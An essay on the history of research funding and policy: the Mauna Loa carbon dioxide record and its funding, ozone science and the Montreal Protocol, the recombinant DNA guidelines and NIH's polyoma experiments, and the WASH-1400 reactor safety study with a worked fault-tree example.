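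Even with access to the data, Soviet and American scientists at the Geneva talks disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and how to handle the measurements (Barth 1998, *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*). Access also did not prevent large mistakes while there were few data. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist who sat on the Berkner panel, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists put the number at about zero. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes there were and underestimated what a network could detect, and nobody could prove him wrong until the new stations had been recording for several years.

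## 1957 to 1987: measuring carbon dioxide and explaining ozone loss

The worldwide seismograph network decayed after the Defense Department stopped paying for it. A record of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii, begun in 1958, has lasted much longer, although its sponsors tried several times to end it or pass it to another agency. From 1971, American agencies paid for large programmes to find out whether aircraft exhaust or aerosol sprays would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. They did so because officials had to decide whether to restrict these emissions. But the ozone hole was discovered in the records of a small British station in Antarctica, where scientists had measured ozone since the 1950s with no such decision in mind.

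### Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa

In the mid-1950s Charles David Keeling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, was studying carbon in river water and needed to know how much carbon dioxide the air contained. Earlier measurements had given erratic values. Keeling used a more accurate instrument, a manometer that measures the pressure of the gas in a fixed volume, and found nearly the same concentration, about 310 parts per million (ppm), wherever he sampled air far from cities and forests. Because this background level was so steady, scientists could reasonably ask whether people were raising it by burning coal and oil.

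Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau suggested measuring carbon dioxide continuously at new stations in Antarctica and near the top of Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano. Roger Revelle, at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, preferred large surveys of the air and ocean about once every ten years. Keeling took a job with Revelle but kept Wexler's support, according to *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (Sundquist and Keeling, 2009), a history that Keeling's son Ralph co-wrote. The International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research campaign, let him try both methods. Much of the money he requested from the Weather Bureau was for infrared analysers and a calibration laboratory.

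In the first year at Mauna Loa, the readings drifted and power cuts stopped the measurements for weeks at a time. Within a few years Keeling could explain the drift as a seasonal cycle, caused by northern plants taking up carbon dioxide as they grow and releasing it as they decay. The concentration was also rising steadily from year to year, at about half the rate at which industry was producing the gas. By 1965 the president's science advisers were using that ratio to predict future levels. The concentration rose from 313 ppm in 1958 to 424.6 ppm in 2024, according to KEYT, a Californian television station.

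Revelle's surveys would have found the rise too, but with much less certainty. In the early 1970s Keeling's group discovered that its analysers had been reading low from the beginning, because it had calibrated them with carbon dioxide mixed into nitrogen, and the oxygen in real air affects the instruments. The group had to raise the whole record by 2.5 to 4 ppm. Most earlier conclusions still held, because they depended on differences between readings, not absolute values. But the concentration rose by only about 9 ppm between 1959 and 1969. If one survey had used the old calibration gas and the next a better one, the error would have been between a quarter and a half of the real change.

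### Whether routine measurement is research

Budget cuts ordered by Congress shut the programme down for a time in 1964, and Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* credits Keeling's persistence with restarting it. The record has no monthly values for February, March and April 1964, although Scripps describes the programme as having run "without interruption". Money for the continuous analyser in Antarctica also ran out, and the record there came to depend on flasks of air that staff filled by hand and sent to California.

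The later threats came from agencies that agreed the measurements were valuable. Through the 1970s and 1980s, officials at the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had absorbed the Weather Bureau, tried to transfer all carbon dioxide monitoring to NOAA. The NSF exists to support discoveries, and a twentieth year of measuring the same gas at the same place didn't seem to qualify. The Department of Energy rescued the programme, but Keeling still had to meet odd conditions, which at one point included producing two new discoveries a year from the record. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) also cites his account of an NSF programme manager's demands. Keeling (1998), in *Rewards and Penalties of Monitoring the Earth*, described how science had changed during his career from a pursuit driven by personal curiosity to a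 worldwide enterprise with strategic and material aims. His work needed an enterprise of that size, but relying on it made him dependent on sponsors who wanted results on a timetable.

The officials had a reasonable case, because an operational agency can plan for decades while a grant lasts a few years, and NOAA did build a much larger network. Keeling answered that the work looked routine only to people who did not do it. His staff compared each working cylinder of reference gas with a more permanent one 20 to 30 times in the field, and checked the permanent ones against others at Scripps at least 50 times before and after use. In 1973 he wrote that some of these technical problems might never be solved "simply because they bore people". A technician who followed the existing procedure perfectly would have kept using the wrong calibration gas.

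The record also produced findings that nobody could have promised in a grant proposal. In 1976 Keeling's colleague Robert Bacastow showed that the growth of carbon dioxide varies with El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Twenty years later Keeling's group found that the northern growing season had lengthened. Sundquist and Ralph Keeling conclude that the distinction between research and routine measurement is not very useful for long-term monitoring. Ralph Keeling now runs the Scripps programme and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the calibration error supports it.

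According to Scripps Institution of Oceanography, Keeling found it easier to get good peer reviews than to keep his funding while agencies changed their priorities, and the threat was greatest in the early 1980s, when three agencies were coordinating closely and each could rely on the others to pay. Keeling also argued that the measurements were important enough to justify two independent programmes at one site, because NOAA's might run into trouble one day.

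### Who pays for the record in 2026

NOAA and Scripps both measure carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, and neither has secure funding. The Scripps programme has relied heavily on research grants. Ralph Keeling used to receive about $700,000 a year from the NSF and the Department of Energy, according to Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*. After the NSF stopped paying around 2010, he cut staff and continued on about $350,000, with help from a private monitoring company that installed a sensor at the observatory. Revkin's *A Vital Challenge* describes how he has since brought together scientists in a Keeling Foundation to sustain this and other long records.

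NOAA's measurements depend on the agency's annual budget. In March 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting team recommended ending the lease on the office in Hilo whose staff maintain the measurements on the mountain. Space Daily quoted Ralph Keeling as saying that the data were solid but the programme behind them was "fragile". That June the administration proposed a 2026 budget with no money for climate research, which would have ended the observatory's funding, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

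Congress kept NOAA's research office despite a proposal to abolish it, giving it $649 million for 2026, down from $738 million in 2024, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). In April 2026 the administration again requested nothing for the office for the following year and proposed to move its research to other parts of NOAA. McKenzie, who reports on science policy for the American Institute of Physics, writes that only some of it would move. NOAA planned to terminate 35 projects and institutes, and the committee's Republican chairman joined Democrats in objecting to some of the cuts, according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing*. The committee's briefing does not mention Mauna Loa. A transfer could leave the measurements there intact, but it would put them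 in an agency with other priorities, much as the NSF tried to do fifty years ago.

### Supersonic aircraft and the first ozone programme

Supersonic airliners fly in the stratosphere, roughly 16 to 20 kilometres up, and their engines emit nitrogen oxides into the ozone layer. In 1970 the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen showed that small amounts of these gases can destroy a great deal of ozone. The main reactions are

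NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The second reaction regenerates the nitric oxide (NO), which can then destroy another molecule of ozone (O₃). In 1971 Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, calculated that a fleet of 500 aircraft might remove a large part of the ozone layer.

In March 1971, before Johnston published, Congress voted to stop funding the American supersonic airliner, mainly because of the aircraft's cost and noise. The Department of Transportation then began the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, which ran until 1974, cost about $20 million and drew on roughly a thousand scientists. Some measured engine emissions, others worked out how the exhaust would spread and react, and others estimated how extra ultraviolet light and a changed climate would affect people and crops and what the damage would cost.

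The programme found that the thirty or so Concordes and Soviet Tupolevs then in prospect would have too small an effect on ozone to detect, but that a fleet of several hundred aircraft with existing engines might destroy about a tenth of the ozone. The executive summary, which the department released in January 1975, emphasised the small fleet and the prospect of cleaner engines. Readers could easily miss the large loss that would follow if the fleet grew and the engines did not improve. Newspapers reported that supersonic aircraft were harmless, and Johnston and other scientists who had worked on the problem protested that the summary had misled the public. Critics had reason to suspect the emphasis because the department had also managed the cancelled American supersonic aircraft project, although anyone could read the detailed volumes.

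The programme began after the vote on the American aircraft, so it could not inform that decision. It came in time for a smaller one in 1976, when the Secretary of Transportation allowed Concorde to land in the United States on trial. It also left behind stratospheric models and a community of chemists who could use them. Its numerical estimates were overturned in the late 1970s, when new laboratory measurements changed the accepted rate of one important reaction. Some models then predicted that aircraft exhaust would slightly increase ozone, until further revisions led them to predict a loss again.

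### Chlorofluorocarbons

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, published the next warning in June 1974. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had supported Rowland's radiochemistry for years, had let him use some of its money to ask what happened to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers valued these gases for spray cans and refrigerators because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason nothing removes them from the lower atmosphere, so they drift up until strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which attacks ozone in the same way as nitric oxide:

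Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction ties it up.

The federal government moved quickly. Congressional committees held hearings from December 1974, and in June 1975 a federal task force called CFCs "a legitimate cause for concern" and recommended restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences agreed. The task force also asked the Justice Department who had the power to impose them. According to *Policy for science for policy* (Pielke and Betsill, 1997), the answer was that one agency could regulate hairspray, another could regulate insecticide, and none could regulate industrial aerosols.

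Congress passed a law in June 1975 that added the upper atmosphere to NASA's mission. NASA already had a reason to study chlorine, because the exhaust of its planned space shuttle would contain it. It became the largest American sponsor of ozone research, paying for satellites, laboratory chemistry and models. The House committee responsible expected NASA to develop instruments and then leave "routine monitoring" to NOAA, the same division of labour that Keeling was resisting for carbon dioxide.

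Industry paid for research too. In 1972, before anyone had suggested that CFCs harmed ozone, DuPont, the largest producer, invited its competitors to pool money for studies of what became of the gases. After 1974 the companies stood to gain if the danger proved small, and they used the remaining uncertainty to argue against early regulation. But their joint panel mostly paid university scientists, who published the results. From 1978 it supported a network of stations that measured how long CFCs last in the air. If some unknown process had been removing them near the ground, the theory that they harmed ozone would have been much weaker. The measurements showed that the gases last for many decades. NASA later helped sustain the network, whose successor still operates.

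The companies were less reliable in pursuing research that depended on the threat of regulation. DuPont largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new restrictions began to look unlikely, and resumed in 1986. A cheap substitute would have lowered the cost of preventing ozone loss, and would have been useful even before scientists settled the exact size of the loss.

Estimates of that size kept changing. The National Academy of Sciences put the eventual ozone loss from continued emissions at about 7% in 1976, about 16% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. A government that adjusted its policy to each new estimate would have tightened its rules and then relaxed them just before evidence of serious loss appeared.

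### The ozone hole

British scientists set up the Halley station in Antarctica for the International Geophysical Year that also started Keeling's record. They measured ozone with a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. The weaker the first is relative to the second, the more ozone lies overhead. They took these measurements mainly to understand how the atmosphere circulates. After 25 years the readings had attracted little attention, and Joe Farman, who ran the work at the British Antarctic Survey, had trouble persuading others that they were worth continuing.

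Farman's colleague Jonathan Shanklin entered a backlog of handwritten readings into a computer. He has recalled preparing a chart for an open day to reassure visitors that ozone had not changed, and finding that recent spring values were lower than the old ones. The group checked the result with a replacement instrument. In May 1985 Farman, Brian Gardiner and Shanklin reported in *Nature* that the ozone over Halley in October had fallen by about 40%, a loss that no official estimate had come close to predicting.

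A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values. Its data-processing software flagged them as probable errors, and the scientists responsible had not yet determined whether they were when the British paper appeared. In 1986 NASA confirmed the loss and showed that it covered an area the size of a continent. The satellite could map the hole, but measuring how far ozone had fallen from its normal level required a record from before the loss began.

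The discovery at Halley is a good reason to keep long records, but its lesson is easy to overstate. People remember Halley and Mauna Loa for what they revealed, while many other stations have recorded for decades without surprising anyone. Still, one spectrophotometer at a base Britain already staffed cost very little compared with a satellite, so such records can be worth keeping even if few of them lead to an important finding.

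### What the negotiators knew in September 1987

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze the consumption of five CFCs and required industrial countries to halve it by 1998. The negotiators could rely on findings that CFCs were accumulating in the air and would stay there for decades, that ultraviolet light would break them apart in the stratosphere, and that chlorine destroyed ozone in the laboratory. A large international assessment in 1985, which NASA led with the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies, had given the delegates a common account of this science.

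They did not have firm evidence that CFCs had already reduced ozone anywhere. Scientists had three rival explanations for the hole. Chlorine might be reacting on the surfaces of icy clouds, as the chemist Susan Solomon and others had proposed in 1986. Changing winds might be bringing in ozone-poor air, or solar activity might be producing extra nitrogen oxides. To test these explanations, NASA and its partners flew two research aircraft from southern Chile in August and September 1987. One flew into the hole on the day of the signing and found that ozone fell steeply where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, rose. The team announced its first results two weeks later.

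The negotiators had deliberately left the ozone hole out of their scientific case. In December 1987, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a rule to carry out the protocol, it still wrote that it had in effect assumed CFCs did not cause the hole. The hole probably increased the pressure for a treaty, because it frightened people and showed that the models could be badly wrong. But the formal case relied on a forecast of future ozone loss, and the forecasts had varied by a factor of about five in ten years.

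The treaty allowed for this uncertainty. The 50% cut was a compromise between the United States, which had wanted to eventually end nearly all use, and European governments that preferred little more than a freeze. The parties also agreed to review the science by 1990 and at least every four years after that. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere as well, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990, with the decisive evidence they had lacked in 1987, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000.

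### Research managers or the law?

In a 1995 article, the political scientist W. Henry Lambright gave the credit to good research management. He called NASA the main institution that built the network linking scientists to the users of their work. He thought that NASA's managers ran the science so that officials could use it, and that the acid rain programme of the 1980s did worse mainly because its management was poorer.

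Pielke and Betsill replied two years later that this left out the law. The Clean Air Act Amendments of August 1977 required the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare" through its effect on the stratosphere. Congress had thus decided in advance how much evidence the EPA needed to regulate. A separate law led to a ban on CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In October 1980, in the last months of the Carter administration, the EPA acknowledged that CFCs were dangerous and proposed to freeze production.

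Ronald Reagan's first head of the EPA did not want to continue. Helped by the Academy's lower estimate in 1982, two members of Congress tried to remove the duty to regulate from the law, but they failed. In May 1983 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, threatened to sue. The EPA considered withdrawing its 1980 finding, but some of its scientists objected, and a court could have demanded evidence that CFCs were safe, which nobody had. Uncertainty usually favours a government that wants to do nothing, but here it made doing nothing harder. The group sued in November 1984, and early in 1985 Lee Thomas, the new head of the EPA, agreed to discuss a settlement.

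The dates support Pielke and Betsill. The EPA came back to the issue before the Halley paper appeared in May 1985, so the ozone hole can't explain its return, contrary to what Lambright had supposed. Their case is weaker on what followed. The two sides settled in December 1985, seven months after the paper appeared, so the discovery may have influenced the terms. By Pielke and Betsill's own account, the EPA promised more research, workshops and support for international talks, which is far less than a 50% cut. An American statute also could not oblige Britain or France, both of which had been cautious about CFCs, to sign anything. Pielke and Betsill acknowledge that the small number of producers and the prospect of substitutes made agreement easier everywhere.

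Lambright's explanation fits the later period better, as Pielke and Betsill largely concede. Once governments had decided to act, NASA's assessments and Antarctic flights answered their technical questions about how far and how fast to cut. Research managers deserve much of the credit for how quickly the treaty became stricter, but they could not make the EPA act in 1983. Even the law was not enough by itself, since a statute also required the acid rain programme to inform policy, and nobody sued when it neglected that duty.

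## 1972 to 1982: the safety of recombinant DNA and of nuclear reactors

In the 1970s two American agencies had to judge the safety of work they funded. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main sponsor of medical research, needed to know whether moving genes between species could create a dangerous organism. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to know how often a reactor core would melt. NIH could test one of the most feared cases on mice. The AEC could not melt reactors to measure how often it happened, so it paid for a model to estimate the frequency.

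### The moratorium and the Asilomar meeting

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, attended a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, she was working towards an experiment that would put genes from SV40, a monkey virus, into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes cancer in hamster cells and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so Robert Pollack, who taught on the course, feared that the altered bacteria could give people cancer. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that he and a colleague drafted a warning to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it. According to the case study *The Asilomar Conference*, Berg's group built the hybrid DNA in 1972, but Berg dropped the plan to put it into living bacteria.

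By 1973 scientists had a much simpler way to join DNA from any two sources. Those who heard about it at a meeting voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the Academy set up a committee led by Berg. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some researchers were already requesting materials for the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including those that would put tumour-virus genes into bacteria. The committee had no evidence that such work was harmful, only a conjecture that new combinations of genes might spread widely in *E. coli*.

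The pause held until February 1975, when scientists from many countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if each laboratory took precautions that matched the suspected danger. In 1976, NIH turned this agreement into detailed guidelines for the researchers it funded. According to Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab*, researchers could do low-risk experiments on an open bench, while the most worrying ones required sealed laboratories. Researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

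Critics complained that the people writing the rules had a stake in them. Time reported that David Hogness, who led the subcommittee that drafted the guidelines, was putting fragments of fruit-fly DNA into bacteria. The bigger weakness was that the rankings of danger were informed guesses. Somebody had to do an experiment to find out whether it was dangerous, and the guidelines made the experiments that looked most dangerous the hardest to do, so NIH did one of them itself.

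### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, designed the test with Mark Israel and Hardy Chan. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in newborn hamsters but has no known effect on people. They put all of the virus's genes into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. Most gene-splicing experiments used only fragments. They could detect even a mild infection because an infected mouse makes antibodies to the virus. If bacteria could carry a tumour virus into an animal, this test was likely to show it, and a positive result would have strengthened the case for strict rules. The team worked in a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

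A negative result would have meant little without a comparison, so the team also tested the virus itself, its DNA alone, and its DNA joined to the carrier DNA that takes it into bacteria. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that the DNA alone was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice by injection, though less than a thousandth of a microgram could still infect them. Mice that ate microgram quantities, a thousand times more, did not become infected.

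The bacteria were even less dangerous. None of the mice that ate or were injected with live bacteria carrying the viral genes became infected. Some forms of the spliced DNA did infect mice when the team injected them without the bacteria, but much less efficiently than the virus did. So the genes still worked, but the bacteria delivered them very poorly.

Critics objected to the choice of bacteria. According to Grist, the critic Susan Wright found a transcript of a planning meeting at which scientists considered using known pathogens but chose weakened bacteria instead. One participant said pathogens made more scientific sense but would be a step "politically in the wrong direction", and another called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist also reports Wright's claim that even the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours, and adds that the disturbing results never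 appeared in a major journal. This last claim is hard to reconcile with the team's paper on tumours in hamsters, which *Science* published in September 1979.

The objection to using weakened bacteria is fair but limited. The guidelines called for weakened strains, so the experiment tested what would happen in a laboratory that followed the rules. It could not show what would happen if the same genes got into a hardier strain from a human gut. It also tested only one kind of harm. Bacteria with a gene for a toxin or a hormone could hurt a person by making the substance, without any DNA entering the person's cells, and the polyoma experiment could not rule that out however many mice stayed healthy.

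### How NIH relaxed the rules

NIH first loosened its guidelines in December 1978, before the main polyoma papers came out in March 1979. It relied mostly on the judgment of infectious disease specialists, who had met in 1977 and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. By 1978 researchers had also completed more than 250 investigations using recombinant DNA, and some of the scientists who had asked for the moratorium now thought the risks were much smaller than they had feared.

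The polyoma results had more influence on the next step. They were direct evidence about tumour viruses, the case that had started the dispute, and NIH's advisory committee had them when it discussed a general relaxation of the guidelines in 1979. From January 1980, NIH allowed most experiments with the standard strain at the lowest level of physical containment. It relaxed the guidelines further in 1982 but rejected a proposal to make them voluntary.

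The moratorium and the guidelines delayed some research, but they were easy to reverse once there was evidence. NIH could run the test without endangering people because polyoma is a mouse virus. Later disputes over pathogen research were harder to settle by experiment, since some of the proposed experiments would create the hazard in question.

### Why the AEC wanted a number

The AEC had been trying to estimate the risk of reactor accidents since the 1950s. In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated what the worst accident might do, but they had no method for estimating how likely it was. When the AEC began an update in 1964, the consequences looked even worse because reactors had become larger. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the government's nuclear regulator, the AEC then hired a contractor to calculate the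 probability of a catastrophe. The contractor's answers ranged from 1 in 100 million a year to 1 in 10 million billion. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. The AEC did not believe these numbers and decided not to publish the update.

In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska and a critic of the AEC, asked to see the update. The agency refused but promised a new study. It also needed to advise Congress on whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. By then engineers in the missile industry had developed better ways to calculate how complicated systems fail. Some AEC officials hoped to use these methods to prove that reactors were safe, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975.

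In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to discuss leading the study. Hanauer was persuaded but wondered whether they dared to attempt it yet, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Rasmussen took the job, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran the study day to day. The study took 60 people and various consultants three years and cost about $4 million, according to its final report, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400.

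### Event trees and fault trees

No core melt had occurred in about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year), so Rasmussen's team could not estimate the chance of one from past melts. But pumps, valves and generators fail fairly often, in power stations and chemical plants as well as in reactors. The team combined the failure rates of these parts with two kinds of diagram.

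An event tree starts with a failure, such as a pipe break that lets cooling water escape, and follows what might happen next. At each branch, a safety system either works or fails. The probability of a path is the probability of the first failure multiplied by the probabilities of the later outcomes on that path.

A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the faults that could cause it. If any one of several faults can cause the failure, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate when the probabilities are small. If the system fails only when several faults occur together, and the faults are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

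Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the emergency cooling needs electricity. When it is needed, the outside power grid has a 0.02 chance of being down and the plant's diesel generators have a 0.05 chance of not starting. Both must fail to cut off the main supply:

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

The controls also need battery power, which has its own 0.001 chance of failing. Losing either supply disables the cooling, so the chance of an electrical failure is

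0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002

If the cooling equipment itself has a 0.01 chance of failing, the event tree has three paths:

| After the pipe breaks | Result | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and cooling both work | Core stays intact | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Electricity works, cooling equipment fails | Core melts | about 10 in a million |
| Electricity fails, so cooling cannot run | Core melts | about 2 in a million |

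The total chance of a melt is about 12 in a million per year. But the multiplication in the first step is valid only if the grid and the generators fail independently. If half the storms or accidents that cut off the grid also disable the generators, the chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, ten times higher, and the total rises to about 21 in a million. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rasmussen's team worked hard to find such links, which are easy to miss because each component can look reliable on its own.

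A real event tree has many more branches. Rasmussen's team examined thousands of paths for one reactor of each of the two main American designs. It used the results to represent the roughly 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980.

### One melt in 20,000 reactor-years

The team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. With 100 reactors, the country would have a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. Many experts had expected melts to be rarer, but the team also concluded that most would do little harm, because the containment building and the ground below would trap most of the radioactivity. The most likely melt would kill fewer than one person. The worst accident the team considered would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year.

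Most people who read any of the report read its executive summary, which compared 100 reactors with plane crashes, fires, earthquakes and meteorites. According to the summary, non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. The comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, the team expected about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or thousands in total. These cancers appeared in a table later in the summary but not in the striking graphs near the front.

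The team stated that its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. Reactors had not run long enough to check this. If cores melted as often as once in 67 reactor-years, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no melt in 200 reactor-years. The absence of melts was therefore strong evidence only against very high rates, and could not show whether the rate was one melt in 200 reactor-years or one in 20,000.

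### The Lewis review

Some of the first doubts came from the AEC's own regulatory staff, whose *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (November 1974) listed reservations about the draft's methods and its treatment of uncertainty. Outsiders sent about 90 letters of comment. Nevertheless, when the NRC published the final version in October 1975, its chairman called it "soundly based and impressive".

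Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, complained in 1977 that Rasmussen's report gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Lewis had already led a study of reactor safety for the American Physical Society. That study did not review Rasmussen's work, but it asked for a "greatly expanded and somewhat redirected" programme of safety research, as Physics Today reported in 1975.

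In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the method but criticized much of how the team had applied it. They could not tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The failure data were often thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and nobody could quantify common-cause failures well. The reviewers also doubted the team's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the total risk.

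A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had shown why they were worried. It burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including 628 important for safety, so one fire disabled equipment meant to provide backup. But the operators improvised repairs and shut the reactors down safely. Rasmussen's team had given little credit for such improvisation, which biased its estimate of the risk upwards. The reviewers found errors in both directions throughout the report and could not tell whether they cancelled out.

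Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton and one of the reviewers, went further and doubted that the method could ever establish with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already shown. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the power companies fund, disagreed. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that Rasmussen's figures were probably too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. The industry had an interest in that conclusion, but neither side could settle the matter by counting accidents.

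The reviewers were harshest about how the study was presented to the public. Outsiders could hardly follow the report's calculations, so they could not check them properly, and the study team had evaded some of the outsiders' better criticisms. The executive summary described the report so poorly that Lewis told the NRC it should not have been attached.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings in a statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. Newspapers reported that the regulator had disowned the study. In the same statement, however, the commission supported wider use of the method and told its staff to use it for purposes that included setting priorities for safety research.

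### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pumps failed, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam but did not close again, so cooling water kept escaping. The instruments suggested that the valve had shut, and the operators, who misunderstood what was happening, turned off pumps that the reactor needed.

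Rasmussen's team had identified slow losses of water like this one as a major danger. Before the study, most safety research had dealt with the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The team estimated that in the pressurised-water reactor it examined, breaks between half an inch and two inches across would cause the core to melt about once in 50,000 reactor-years, compared with about once in 330,000 for breaks more than six inches across. Small breaks were about ten times more common, and the emergency systems for dealing with them were not much more reliable than those for large breaks.

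The answer had been available since 1975, but it had hardly changed what the NRC studied. In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the agency's researchers and regulators gave too little attention to small breaks, human error and disturbances that force a reactor to shut down. Six months later all three contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

The study had not predicted the exact sequence. Its fault trees had no path in which operators misread an instrument and switched off the pumps, and the plant it analysed came from a different manufacturer. Bartel is generous in crediting the team with predicting that the containment would limit the release. To keep the calculation manageable, the team had assumed that a core would either melt completely or not at all. At Three Mile Island the core melted partly and the molten fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel, an outcome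 the model did not include.

The accident also did not settle whether the team's estimate of melt frequency was right. American power reactors had run for perhaps 400 reactor-years by then. If the estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years was correct, the chance of a melt by that point was about 2%. This is reason to suspect that the estimate was too low, but a single accident is weak evidence. Robert Budnitz, one of Lewis's reviewers and later head of the NRC's research office, said in 2015 that the frequencies had turned out "more or less right". In 1990, a larger NRC study of five plants found somewhat lower risks, but by then the NRC had required many changes in response to the accident.

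### Using the model to choose research

A model with an unreliable total can still help a funder compare problems. The analyst changes one probability and recalculates the total to see how much it changes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of a pump that has been broken for six months. The analyst sets the pump's chance of working to zero, and the increase in the risk of core damage shows how serious the fault was.

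The same can be done for research. In the example above, halving the failure rate of the cooling equipment would cut the chance of a melt from about 12 to 7 in a million, while halving that of the diesel generators would cut it only to about 11.5. But if nobody knows how often one event disables both the grid and the generators, the total could be anywhere from 12 to 21 in a million. Finding that out would reduce the uncertainty much more than measuring the generators' ordinary failure rate more precisely. If such events turned out to be common, the plant's owner could move the generators or protect them better.

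Comparisons like these are more reliable than totals because an error that doubles the probability of every path leaves the ranking unchanged. Errors that affect only some paths can still change the ranking, and it omits any path that nobody has thought of. This is why the Lewis group wanted analysts to state the limits of their knowledge where data were poor instead of forcing an estimate.

Levine, who had become the NRC's research director, had been trying to fill the gaps since 1976, and after Three Mile Island he had much more support. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed a way to include earthquakes in the models. A team at Sandia National Laboratories studied fires and human error, two of the subjects on which the reviewers had found Rasmussen's work weakest. But using the results in regulation could take much longer. In 1975, Rasmussen's study had identified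 a complete loss of alternating-current power as an important danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

### A result that could embarrass the sponsor

NIH paid for gene splicing, wrote the rules for it and used its own staff to test the danger, so it had a conflict of interest much like that of the AEC, and of the bomb designers who judged their own risks in the 1940s. But NIH could not easily have explained away infected mice, and another laboratory could have repeated the experiment. An overly optimistic assumption in the reactor study was much harder to detect, because it might be one of hundreds of failure rates, and reactors could run safely for years whether it was right or wrong.

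A sponsor with a stake in the answer should therefore look for an experiment that could produce a result it doesn't want, and let critics help choose the conditions. The planners of the polyoma test did better at finding such an experiment than at involving critics. If only a model is possible, outsiders need to be able to rerun it with their own assumptions, which they could not do with the model in Rasmussen's report.

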